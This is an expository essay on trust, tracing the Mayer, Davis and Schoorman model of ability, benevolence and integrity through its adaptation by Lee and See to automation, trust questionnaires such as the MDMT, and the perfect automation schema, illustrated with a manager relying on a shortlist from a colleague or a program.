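# Trust in people and trust in machines: shared values, expected consistency and learning from mistakes

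## What is trust, and what makes someone trustworthy?

Psychologists and management scholars define trust as a willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully watch or control. Research on trust began with relations between people, such as employees and their supervisors or firms and their partners. Automation researchers later adopted much of its vocabulary to describe how people deal with alarms, decision aids, robots and, most recently, conversational AI systems. The vocabulary fits machines awkwardly in one respect, because people judge one another partly by their principles and a machine may have none. How much of the account of trust between people applies to machines depends on what that account contains, which is less obvious than everyday use of the word suggests.

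Suppose a manager has 200 applicants for a vacancy and time to interview five. A colleague in the personnel department, or a program that scores applications, draws up the shortlist, and she will not read the other 195 applications. If the shortlist is poor, she may hire the wrong person or never learn that the right one applied, and either way she is responsible for the decision.

### A definition with a condition attached

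Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, set out to separate trust from its causes and effects, which earlier writers had often confused with it. They define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to what another party, the trustee, does. The trustor is willing because they expect the trustee to perform a particular action that matters to them, and this willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

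To be vulnerable, the trustor must have something important to lose. A manager who plans to interview all two hundred applicants anyway loses nothing if her colleague's shortlist is bad, so she doesn't need to trust him. Willingness is a state of mind, separate from any act, so she can trust him for years without ever asking him for a shortlist or risking anything. Her willingness must also not depend on being able to monitor his work. She does not trust him with the task if she would hand it over only if she could reread every application.

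Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to trust in an identifiable other party who is "perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". They contrast this with a farmer who plants a crop. He takes a serious risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because there is nobody there to whom he makes himself vulnerable. Forecasts do not change this, since meteorologists report on the weather but do not control it. The colleague in personnel clearly meets the condition. A scoring program is a less clear case, and philosophers disagree about whether trust is the right word for anyone's attitude to it. But the condition concerns only how the trustee appears to the trustor, so a program that the manager believes has a will of its own would satisfy it, whether or not it has one.

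Trust is easy to confuse with cooperation and confidence. An employee may cooperate with a coworker she distrusts because she knows that a powerful manager would punish the coworker for harming her. She has little at risk, so her cooperation is not evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, also distinguish trust from confidence. People who leave the house without a weapon are confident, because they mostly do not consider the alternative. Someone trusts when they recognise that they have a choice and that the other party could disappoint them, and go ahead anyway. A manager who uses whatever list she is sent, and to whom it has never occurred that she could do otherwise, has confidence in Luhmann's sense.

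The remaining idea, predictability, matters most for what follows, since many earlier definitions of trust nearly equated the two. Mayer and colleagues give the counterexample of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His subordinates know what will happen if they bring him bad news, so they keep it to themselves. His predictability makes them less willing to be vulnerable to him. Predictability can still encourage cooperation, but it may come from rules or supervision rather than the person, and without those, people might no longer be willing to be vulnerable. A colleague who puts his friends at the top of every shortlist is also predictable, but that doesn't help the manager, who needs to expect steady behaviour that also serves her.

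### From propensity to the three factors

The model that Mayer and colleagues built on this definition is a sequence of steps that ends in a feedback loop, and it starts with the trustor. Some people trust more readily than others, and Mayer and colleagues treat this propensity to trust as a stable trait, shaped by upbringing, personality and culture. Psychologists had measured something like it since the 1960s, using questionnaires with items on, for instance, whether parents usually keep their promises. At the extremes, some people trust blindly, even where most others would see clear warning signs, and some hardly trust at all. Proposition 1 is that people with a higher propensity trust a trustee more before they have any information about that trustee. When a new colleague joins the personnel department, the manager's trust in him on the first day therefore depends mostly on her own propensity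 to trust.

Propensity cannot explain why a person trusts one colleague and not another. Mayer and colleagues explain this by the trustee's trustworthiness, meaning the qualities the trustor perceives in the trustee that give grounds for trust. Earlier authors had proposed between one and ten such qualities. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to ability, benevolence and integrity. They point out in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* bases a speaker's credibility on a similar set: intelligence, goodwill and character.

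Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a specific domain. A first-rate technical analyst, for example, may be the wrong person to contact an important customer, and a colleague who is good at spotting talented engineers may be hopeless at spotting talented salespeople. So a question about whether you trust someone is incomplete unless it specifies what you would trust them to do.

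Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any selfish profit motive. It implies that the trustee has some attachment to the trustor in particular. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required or paid to.

Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who faithfully pursues profit at any cost has a personal kind of integrity, but a trustor who rejects that principle will not see him as having the kind that matters for her trust. People judge integrity from evidence that includes the consistency of the trustee's past actions, reports from third parties, the trustee's sense of justice, and whether his deeds match his words. Mayer and colleagues add that consistency is not sufficient, because a person may be consistently self-serving.

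Under Proposition 2, trust depends on the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the trustor's propensity to trust. The three factors can vary separately. If the colleague is an excellent judge of applicants and scrupulously honest but has no special regard for the manager, she would probably accept his list. She might still hesitate to tell him that last year's bad hire was her mistake, even though knowing this would help him avoid repeating it, because an honest colleague with no attachment to her could decide that the firm ought to know. A kind colleague with poor judgement could do her more harm. The case is harder if he is able and devoted to her but treats others dishonestly, because she has good reason to expect good treatment but may wonder how long it will last. Mayer and colleagues give no rule for this case, but they suggest that whether she trusts him depends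 partly on her propensity to trust, which on their account also amplifies the effect of the three factors.

Under Propositions 3 and 4, integrity should have its most noticeable effect early in a relationship, and the effect of benevolence should grow as the relationship develops. The reason is that the manager can learn about a new colleague's integrity from others, or by watching how he deals with them, before she has dealt with him much herself. His benevolence towards her shows only in how he treats her, so she needs repeated contact to judge it. Sometimes she must make herself vulnerable before she can collect the evidence, a step that Mayer and colleagues compare to blind faith. The propositions describe the order in which she learns about each quality, and do not imply that integrity stops mattering once the two know each other well.

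### Risk, action and the return loop

Whether the manager acts on the list depends on perceived risk as well as trust. Mayer and colleagues call making oneself vulnerable to a particular trustee "risk taking in relationship", and in their Proposition 5 they describe it as a function of trust and the perceived risk of the act. Here, perceived risk covers how much harm a bad hire would do, how much a good one would help, and whether a probation period would let the manager undo a mistake, but nothing about the trustee. She acts if her trust exceeds the perceived risk, and does not if the risk is greater. Mayer and colleagues offer no common scale for the two, so the comparison can't be used to calculate a decision. It does explain how the same manager, with the same trust in the same colleague, can accept his list for a summer internship and insist on reading every application for a finance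 director.

The outcome of the act then affects later trust. Mayer and colleagues propose in Proposition 6 that it does so by changing the trustor's perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity, which determine trust at the next encounter. Some earlier theorists held that good and bad results change trust directly. If three of the five people on the list turn out to be unqualified, the manager has to decide what went wrong. Her colleague may be unable to read a technical CV, which would lower her view of his ability. He may not have bothered because the vacancy was hers, which would lower her view of his benevolence, or he may have been doing favours, which would lower her view of his integrity.

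Context also affects these judgements. Employees who see a middle manager contradict his earlier decision may doubt his integrity until they learn that he acted on orders from above. Where an organisation controls behaviour tightly, a trustor may attribute good conduct to the controls and learn nothing about the person. Mayer and colleagues conclude that a strong control system could inhibit the growth of trust.

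### What rules and contracts can repair

Organisations nevertheless turn to controls when trust is low. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) examined why formal rules, contracts and other legalistic measures so often failed to restore trust. They distinguished task-specific reliability, which is whether a person will do a given piece of work dependably, from value congruence, which is how compatible an employee's beliefs and values are with the organisation's cultural values. They argued that legalistic measures address only worries about reliability and leave worries about values unchanged.

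Suppose the manager discovers that three well-qualified applicants were missing from her colleague's last list. If he was careless, a checklist and a second reader will fix most of the problem. If he left them out because they were over fifty and he thinks older people do not belong in the firm, the checklist may put their names back on the list, but the manager will still doubt his judgement on anything it does not cover.

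Sitkin and Roth illustrated the theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS. The choice makes sense because stigma attaches to the person, not to how well they do the job. *Legalistic organizational responses to catastrophic illness* (1993), an article on the same subject, reports that legalistic approaches helped organisations limit their legal liability and keep their legitimacy but only partly protected employees' rights, which fits the theory. However, HIV/AIDS is a single, extreme case, so it can illustrate the theory but doesn't test it.

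Later research on contracts between firms gives the idea some support but also complicates it. *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict*, a study of firms in dispute, separates contract terms that control a partner from terms that coordinate the work. Control terms raised trust in the partner's competence but lowered trust in its goodwill, and on balance they made continued collaboration less likely. Coordination terms raised trust in competence and made continued collaboration more likely. Sitkin and Roth claim only that rules fail to address the problem of values, whereas in this study control terms reduced trust in the partner's goodwill. The two results are not exactly comparable, though, because goodwill is closer to benevolence than to shared values. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) also lists contracts and surveillance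 systems among the causes of distrust, along with the perception that another party's values differ from one's own.

Edwards and Cable (2009), in *The Value of Value Congruence*, combined four explanations of why shared values matter into a single model, which they tested on employees of four organisations. People with similar values may communicate more easily, find one another's behaviour easier to predict, like one another more, or trust one another more. In this model, predictability is separate from trust, a distinction Mayer and colleagues had also drawn carefully.

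Value congruence and integrity are similar, as Mayer and colleagues acknowledge, but they differ in whose standard applies. Sitkin and Roth compare the trustee's values with an organisation's culture, whereas Mayer and colleagues leave the judgement to the trustor. For example, a firm's culture might prize graduates of a few famous universities, and an employee who shares that preference might shortlist accordingly. His values are congruent with the organisation's, but if his manager thinks the preference is snobbery, he falls short on integrity in her view. An employee who quietly ignored the preference would lack value congruence but show integrity by the manager's standard. Some later writers use "value congruence" for either comparison, so readers of a study that reports an effect of "shared values" need to check whose values the researchers compared.

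The word "reliability" causes similar confusion. Sitkin and Roth associate it with tasks and contrast it with values. In the 1995 model, a trustee who is unreliable in the sense of undependable loses integrity. A colleague who delivers late, or delivers lists of uneven quality, could therefore have a reliability problem in one scheme and a character problem in the other.

### How far the evidence supports the three factors

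Mayer and colleagues offered propositions but no data. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) was the largest early test of their propositions. It is a meta-analysis, which averages correlations from many studies and gives larger studies more weight. It covered 119 articles containing 132 independent samples of adults in working or other task-focused settings. The averages below are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires, which otherwise makes relationships look weaker than they are. They exclude any trust scale that already contained questions about the trustee's ability or character, since the overlapping questions alone would have made the scale correlate with those factors.

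| What the trustor perceives or brings | Corrected correlation with trust | Unique coefficient | Samples (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 | 18 (3,885) |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 | 20 (3,326) |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 | 35 (7,284) |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 | 10 (1,514) |

The correlations consider each factor alone, while the unique coefficients come from a statistical model that includes all four. Each coefficient estimates how much trust differs, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that factor but are alike on the others. All four coefficients were statistically significant. This supports Proposition 2 reasonably well and addresses a doubt raised by some earlier studies, which had not found separate effects for benevolence and integrity. Propensity had a small effect even when people had information about the trustee,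 so it still matters after first acquaintance.

Perceived integrity correlated at .66 with perceived ability and at .68 with perceived benevolence, so people who thought a trustee was honest also tended to think him able and kind. When predictors overlap this much, it is hard to estimate how much each one contributes separately, so the drop from .62 to .15 for integrity does not show that principles matter little compared with competence. Colquitt and colleagues suspected that respondents may find it hard to distinguish the three ideas in a questionnaire, or that the ideas themselves overlap. For example, showing concern for someone counts as benevolence in the 1995 model, but research on fairness at work treats it as a form of justice, which is part of integrity.

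The correlation between integrity and trust also varied between studies. Statistical noise and measurement error accounted for only about 4 per cent of this variation, so differences in the settings must have mattered. One such difference may be the trustee's position, since the corrected correlation was .67 for trust in leaders but .13 for trust in coworkers. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises are more salient where one party has power over the other. The coworker figure would weaken the shortlist example, in which the colleague is a coworker, but it comes from just four samples with 897 people, and their results varied widely. I would not rely on it without more samples of that kind.

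Trust correlated moderately (.42) with risk taking, which in these studies meant such things as delegating an important task, sharing information openly or choosing not to monitor. Handing over a shortlist is a risk of this kind. Trust was also associated with somewhat better performance of the trustor's own job (.33). The findings did not fully support the assumption in the 1995 model that ability, benevolence and integrity affect risk taking only through trust. Colquitt and colleagues found that a model with additional direct paths fitted the data better. With trust included (coefficient .25), ability still had a coefficient of .12 for risk taking and integrity one of .15. Another person's competence and honesty seem to influence people's actions partly through something other than what trust questionnaires measure. Emotional commitment to the organisation explained some, but by no means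 all, of the factors' remaining effects on behaviour.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, many of which asked the same people about everything at once. That can inflate correlations, and it leaves the direction of cause open, because a manager who already trusts her colleague may rate his ability generously. Colquitt and colleagues also tested no hypotheses about the age of a relationship, so these figures neither support nor weaken Propositions 3 and 4, which concern integrity early in a relationship and benevolence later.

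### Reliance and calibration

Discussing trust in machines requires two more terms. The first is reliance, the behaviour of using or following an agent, whether a person or a program. It resembles risk taking in relationship but is wider, since people also rely on things when little is at stake or when they have no alternative. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. The manager may distrust a list but follow it because the interviews start tomorrow, or trust it and still go through every application because company policy requires her to. A researcher who records only what she does with the list measures her reliance, and needs to question her to learn about her trust.

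Calibration is how closely trust in an agent matches what the agent can do. The 1995 model does not account for it, because the model uses the trustor's perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity, which can be wrong. A manager who fully trusts an incompetent colleague fits the model as well as one who fully trusts a competent colleague. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure how good each colleague's shortlists are and compare the result with the manager's trust.

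In principle, feedback from outcomes should make trust better calibrated over time, as each result corrects the trustor's perceptions. This can fail with shortlists. The manager meets the five people on the list, so she finds out within the week if they are weak. But she never meets the other 195 applicants, so she doesn't find out when the list leaves out the best one. Her trust in the person or machine that compiled it can keep rising while the omissions continue.

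## How was a model of trust between people adapted to machines?

Engineers took up the psychology of trust because operators were using automation badly in two opposite ways. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they offered. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004), treats both as failures of calibration, in which the crew trusted the automation too much and the mill operators trusted it too little. The idea that trust might govern how people use machines, as it governs how they depend on one another, goes back at least to the engineer Thomas Sheridan in 1975.

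Bonnie Muir made the earliest adaptation, building a theory of trust in machines from two accounts of trust between people. She published a first version in 1987, eight years before the model of Mayer and colleagues appeared. The first account came from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who defined trust as three expectations: that the familiar order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will put someone else's interests before their own when they have a duty to. The second came from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, psychologists who studied couples and described how trust grows from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir's full framework of 1994 pairs each of Barber's expectations with each of these three stages, as Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Each of the nine cells in the resulting grid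 gives an example of what a person might expect of a machine at a given level of experience.

### Performance, process and purpose

John Lee and Neville Moray supplied the terms that later researchers adopted. In an experiment published in 1992, operators ran a simulated plant for pasteurising milk and rated their trust in its performance, process and purpose on separate scales. Lee and See report that changes in how well the plant performed affected the performance ratings most, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most. A fault in one automatic controller also did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

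Lee and Moray also found that a fault's effect on trust was largest immediately and then faded exponentially, so trust had a kind of inertia. In a 1994 study, an equation of this form accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. This pattern resembles the feedback loop in the 1995 model, but the loop can break when an operator switches to manual control after a fault and no longer sees what the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason why trust did not recover fully when the controller improved.

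Lee and See then used the three terms, performance, process and purpose, to sort the qualities named in fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about people. They placed ability under performance, integrity under process and benevolence under purpose.

| Basis of trust | What the operator wants to know | In the case of a shortlisting program | Matching factor in the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|---|
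| Performance | What does the machine do, and how reliably? | Were the people on its earlier lists any good? | Ability |
| Process | How does it work, and does its method suit the situation? | What does it score, and does that suit this vacancy? | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why did its designers build it, and does this use fall within their intent? | Did its makers intend it for engineers or for shop staff? | Benevolence |

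Operators can also use one basis for trust to infer another. A manager who sees several good shortlists may infer that the program's method is sound. If she knows what its makers intended it to do, she can guess at the method before seeing any lists. Lee and See expect trust to weaken when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes.

Lee and See also changed the definition of trust to cover both people and machines. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation, provided that it actively does something on the trustor's behalf. Lee and See dropped Mayer and colleagues' requirement that the other party appear to act with volition. Mayer and colleagues had also defined trust as a willingness. Lee and See argue that a willingness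 is already an intention to act, and that other things besides trust, such as workload and self-confidence, affect intentions. For example, an overworked manager may be willing to use the program's list on a busy day even though her attitude to the program has not changed.

Of the three pairs, ability and performance match most directly. More of the meaning of integrity is lost when it is adapted into process. In the 1995 model, a trustee with integrity adheres to principles that the trustor accepts. Lee and See keep this wording for people, but say that an operator will tend to trust a machine if its algorithms "can be understood and seem capable of achieving the operator's goals". Someone can understand a method, agree that it works and still find it repugnant. Process mostly covers whether the method is sound, which is closer to ability than to character.

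### Where shared values went

The mapping also separates shared values from integrity. Mayer and colleagues treat Sitkin and Roth's value congruence as close to integrity. Lee and See match integrity to process but list value congruence under purpose, next to benevolence. Questionnaires that follow the 1995 model still group shared values with integrity. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, 2024) reproduces a set of items for use with any agent, in which "I like the agent's values" is an integrity item.

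Lee and See do not comment on the difference, but their wording suggests how it arose. For Mayer and colleagues, a benevolent trustee wants to do the trustor good. Lee and See describe benevolence as the extent to which the trustee's intentions and motivations are aligned with the trustor's, which makes shared values look like a form of benevolence. They then explain value congruence in terms of whether the trustee has a motive to lie, an idea they take from 1950s research on persuasion. This is much narrower than what Sitkin and Roth meant. The colleague who leaves out applicants over fifty may have no motive to lie about it and may tell the manager openly, but she will still distrust his judgement.

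With a machine, purpose refers to the use its designers had in mind, so a question about shared values becomes a question about what the designers wanted and whether anyone has told the operator. This matters little for a pump, which has no principles to compare with anyone's, but the shortlisting program is a harder case. Suppose its makers wanted it to find people who would stay in the job, and it learned from the firm's records to mark down applicants over fifty. The makers' aim is unobjectionable and the manager is using the program as they intended, so she has no complaint about its purpose. If older recruits did leave sooner, the method also serves the goal. Yet she would stop trusting a human colleague who ranked people by that rule. She can object under process if she counts fair treatment of applicants among her own goals, but nothing in the scheme prompts her to consider it.

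### Intentions and their designers

Lee and See recognise that the transfer has limits, and they name three differences between trust in people and trust in automation. The most serious is that "automation lacks intentionality". They consider this especially awkward for purpose, because loyalty, benevolence and value congruence all reflect what the trustee intends. The mapping is therefore weakest for the qualities they regard as the most fundamental elements of trust between people.

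Lee and See's main reply is that designers make automation for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions even if it has none itself. This gives the operator intentions to ask about, but if the manager trusts the program because its makers meant well, she is trusting the makers. Their good intentions help her only if they managed to build them into the program. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a distinction by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Intended values are those the designers hope to serve, embodied values are those they succeed in building into the system, and realised values are those that come about in use. Lee and See assume that intended values become embodied values, but a firm can intend to treat applicants fairly and sell a program that does not.

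They add that people may attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. This would meet the 1995 model's condition about volition, but it would not make trust better calibrated, since a person can attribute goodwill to a machine that has none.

The second difference is that trust between people is mutual. A colleague who knows that the manager depends on him may take care over her shortlist to earn her goodwill, whereas the program doesn't know that she depends on it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) asked participants to run a pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump. Some participants could delegate to an automatic controller. Others believed they were delegating to another operator, although the same automatic controller did the work. Those who thought they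 had a human partner delegated more readily if they felt they seemed untrustworthy to others. Participants who knew they were using the automatic controller showed no such concern, and their decisions followed their trust in it more closely. One possible explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel fully responsible when the partner is a machine.

The controller behaved identically in both conditions, so its competence cannot explain the difference. A researcher who records only how often people delegate may misjudge their trust in a human partner more than their trust in a machine, because motives other than trust also affect whether people delegate to a human.

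### Faith at the beginning or at the end

The third difference is the order in which the bases of trust become important. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) argued that partners in a close relationship rely first on predictability, the ability to anticipate what the other will do. Next comes dependability, a judgement about the partner's character more than about particular acts. Last comes faith, a general confidence that one can count on the partner. Lee and See pair these stages with performance, process and purpose. The sequence fits the 1995 model's proposition that benevolence gains influence as a relationship develops. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as they computerised, described operators moving in a similar way from trial and error to understanding, and then to faith in the technology.

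Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order. When she and Moray tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant in 1996, they found the reverse. Faith mattered first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See point out that operators had read what the automation was for before they saw how it performed, so they started with high trust in its purpose. A manager is in the same position on the day her firm installs a shortlisting program, because she has read the supplier's account of it but has not yet seen a list. Lee and See do not think the result reveals a deep difference between people and machines. People in temporary groups and virtual teams also have to trust one another at once, without going through stages. Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are kinds of information, and that trust develops according to which kind is available.

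Later experiments have cast doubt on the finding that prompted this explanation. Jieun Lee, who is not the Lee of Lee and See, reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. She then applied the framework to drivers of a partly automated car in a simulator, and later ran the plant experiment again with engineering students. Overall trust generally depended most on dependability, from the first encounter onwards. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two pasteurisation experiments by researchers who had once failed to reproduce the 1996 result. Dependability again came first, and predictability and faith became important later. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a catalogue of replications that lists one for the original study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, and records it as failed.

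These experiments contradict both the order that Muir predicted and the one that she and Moray found. But there are few of them, and at least one was very small, so they do not establish that dependability always comes first. They also do not settle whether Lee and See are right about information. Lee and See's account allows any order, so a fair test would have to vary what operators learn about a machine before they use it and predict the order in advance.

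The comparison is also weak because operators and spouses may give the same rating for quite different reasons. Faith in a marriage comes after years of evidence and goes beyond it, while faith at the outset in the pasteurisation plant meant believing a written description.

### Whether the questionnaires measure the same thing

This problem affects most of the research that compares trust in people with trust in machines, because researchers usually measure perceived trustworthiness with questionnaires. Esterwood and colleagues name three scales as the most popular in research on robots. One, from the 1995 model, was written for people, another for automation and the third mainly for robots.

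| Scale | Written for | Items | Examples about character or goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale based on the 1995 model | People | 17 | "sound principles seem to guide" the agent's behaviour |
| Checklist for Trust (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) | Automation | 12 | deceptive; underhanded; has integrity |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, 2019 version | Robots, also people | 16 | principled; sincere; candid |
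| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, second version | Robots | 20 | moral; kind; has goodwill |

Esterwood and colleagues argue that the scales overlap so much that there is no good reason to prefer one for people and another for machines. They assign nearly every item to ability, benevolence or integrity. Even the Checklist for Trust, whose makers derived it from a comparison of trust in people, in machines and in general, has items about deception and integrity. But respondents may interpret similarly worded items differently for people and machines. Esterwood and colleagues count the checklist's item about whether the agent's actions will have a harmful outcome under benevolence. That is reasonable for a colleague, but a passenger who agrees with the item about a lift is probably thinking of faulty cables rather than ill will.

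Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) organise their review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, around the 1995 model but warn that its factors of trustworthiness are the part that "translates least cleanly" to automation. They write that people and machines both have ability, but that people may not perceive integrity or benevolence in some agents at all.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is the most deliberate attempt to adapt a model of trust between people to machines. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle based it on a definition in which trust rests on expectations about "some mix of performance" and morality, as quoted in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). A person can therefore trust a simple machine on its performance alone. Law and Scheutz (2019) make a similar distinction in *Trust*, a survey of robot experiments published in 2018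 and 2019, where they sort definitions and measures into performance-based and relation-based trust.

*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) sets out a version in which respondents rate an agent from 0 to 7 on sixteen words or phrases. Eight concern capacity, split into reliable and capable, and eight concern morality, split into ethical and sincere. Respondents can choose "Does Not Fit" instead of a number for any item, because some of the moral words may not suit a simple machine. Answers within each group of four items agree well, with internal consistency between .79 and .92 (the maximum is 1). This shows that people who rate the items do so coherently, but not that the score measures trust. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database found no validity test reported in the 2021 chapter that presents the scale.

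In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) tested how often respondents reject the moral items. They showed participants a robot without a human form that was helping people leave a burning building, and let them mark any item as not applicable, either to this robot or to robots in general. Participants marked the sincere and ethical items as not applicable to robots in general more often than the capable and reliable ones. Some participants seem to think that moral terms do not apply to robots, rather than that robots lack principles in the way a dishonest colleague does.

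In a second study, participants saw a humanoid robot playing a game and rejected fewer items, including items they were supposed to have judged inapplicable to every robot. An opinion about robots in general should not depend on which robot the respondent has just seen, so these answers probably reflect that robot more than a settled view of machines. The result also somewhat supports Lee and See's expectation that people attribute intentions more readily to machines with human characteristics. Since the robot's appearance and task changed together, the studies cannot show which caused the difference.

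Overall trust scores changed little despite the "not applicable" answers. This is reassuring for a researcher who wants a single number, but it also means that the overall score can't show that some questions didn't fit. Comparisons between people and machines can also go wrong. Ullman and Malle tell researchers using the MDMT to treat "Does Not Fit" as missing and average the remaining items. Suppose the manager gives her colleague 5 on all eight moral items, for a moral trust score of 5. For the program, she marks six of the items as not fitting and gives the other two a 6. The program scores 6, so she appears to trust it more than her colleague, although she thinks most of the questions make no sense for it. Without the "Does Not Fit" option, she would have to invent answers to those questions, perhaps a low number or the midpoint, and the program could score lower than the colleague for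 an equally poor reason.

Researchers could reduce the damage by reporting how many respondents rejected each item as well as the average. This is more important for the second version of the MDMT because more of its items are moral. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists twenty items, of which twelve are moral, compared with half in the earlier version. The moral items are grouped as ethical, transparent and benevolent. Adding benevolence brings the scale closer to the 1995 model, but also increases the share of items that respondents may find inapplicable to machines. Esterwood and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet robustly compared how well these scales work for different kinds of agent.

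Shared values are even harder to find in these scores. Respondents can rate an agent as principled, sincere and ethical, but no item in either version of the MDMT directly measures whether they accept its principles. The Checklist for Trust has no such item either. The closest is the statement about liking the agent's values, which is one of seventeen items in the scale based on the 1995 model.

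## What do people expect of machines that they do not expect of people?

Before a manager sees any shortlists, she already has some idea of how a colleague's will differ from a program's. She probably expects the colleague to do worse on some days than others, to make allowances when a vacancy is unusual, and to improve if she complains. She may expect the program to be exact and tireless, and to keep treating applications the same way whatever she says. These beliefs affect how much she trusts each of them at the start and how she interprets a bad list.

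### From beliefs about machines to trust in them

In *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), a review of how trust develops in human and automated advisers, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argue that people see one another as adaptable and machines as unvarying. People also expect a machine to do the job it was built for almost perfectly, but expect other people to make mistakes. On their account, trust in a machine therefore starts high, while trust in a person starts lower because that person's abilities, values and intentions are uncertain. Because people hold machines to a higher standard, they watch them more closely for errors and forgive those errors less readily.

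On this account, a machine has an advantage at first because nobody worries about its character, and it keeps that advantage only until someone does. The manager may wonder whether a new colleague has favourites but may not think to wonder the same about the program.

Madhavan and Wiegmann hoped the comparison would help designers build decision aids that people respond to more as they respond to each other. That would help where people judge a machine too harshly. But if the manager forgave the program's errors as she would a colleague's, and the program was bound to repeat them, her trust would match the program's reliability less well than before.

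Only experiments in which machines make mistakes can test the steps about attention and forgiveness. Researchers can study the beliefs, and the initial trust that should follow from them, before a machine makes a mistake.

### Performance, constancy and adjustment

The chain contains three beliefs about machines that are easy to confuse. The first is that the machine performs well, so nearly all its shortlists are good. The second is that it is constant, so its shortlists will be as good or as bad in March as in January. The third is that it cannot adjust, so it will not allow for an unusual vacancy or change after a complaint. The word "invariant" covers both constancy and the inability to adjust.

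None of the three guarantees the others, except that a machine that almost never errs cannot vary much. A program that ranked applicants by the length of their CVs would be perfectly constant but useless. A sensor that drifts as it ages is neither constant nor able to correct itself. People may even need to adjust what they do to get constant results. For example, a colleague produces equally good lists of engineers and shop staff because he looks for different things in each.

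Each belief also leads to a different reaction to a bad list. If the manager expected high performance, the list surprises her, though a warning that the program makes mistakes could have softened the surprise. If she expected the program to behave consistently, she will take one bad list as a sign of more to come. If she thinks the program cannot adjust, an apology from its supplier gives her no reason to expect better unless the supplier has changed the program. A researcher who observes only that her trust fell cannot tell which belief was responsible.

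### Where the perfect automation schema came from

These expectations are best known as the perfect automation schema. In psychology, a schema is a preexisting set of beliefs about a kind of thing. People with this schema believe that automation almost never makes errors and that, if it does, it is broken. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed it to explain a puzzling result in their experiments at Cameron University.

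*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a soldier in camouflage in about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post. They saw each photograph for three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. A "contrast detector" helped them. They were told that this program scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. In some experiments they gave their own answer before they saw the detector's. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants justified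 ignoring the detector by writing that they trusted it less than themselves.

This result could simply mean that people prefer their own judgement to anyone else's. To test whether machines fare worse than people, the team compared reliance on automated and human aids in three further experiments, with nearly 275 students in all. The students again tended to rely on themselves. When asked, they said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but in practice they were more likely to neglect an automated aid. The researchers explained the mismatch by assuming that students held a perfect automation schema, meaning that they expected machines to be nearly perfect. Students with this expectation would rate a machine above a person, but would give up on the machine when it made mistakes that they already expected from a person.

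The explanation is plausible, but the schema was an assumption that reconciled two sets of data, and nobody could measure it until 2015. The students' choices are also a weak guide to what they already believed about machines, because the order in which people see two answers seems to affect whether they rely on a machine too little or too much. In another experiment with the same kind of photographs, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They answered wrongly in 27 per cent of the trials in which the detector was wrong, and in 13 per cent of those in which it was right. Dzindolet and Beck's team read this as a sign that students now relied on the detector too much. The pattern held whether the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

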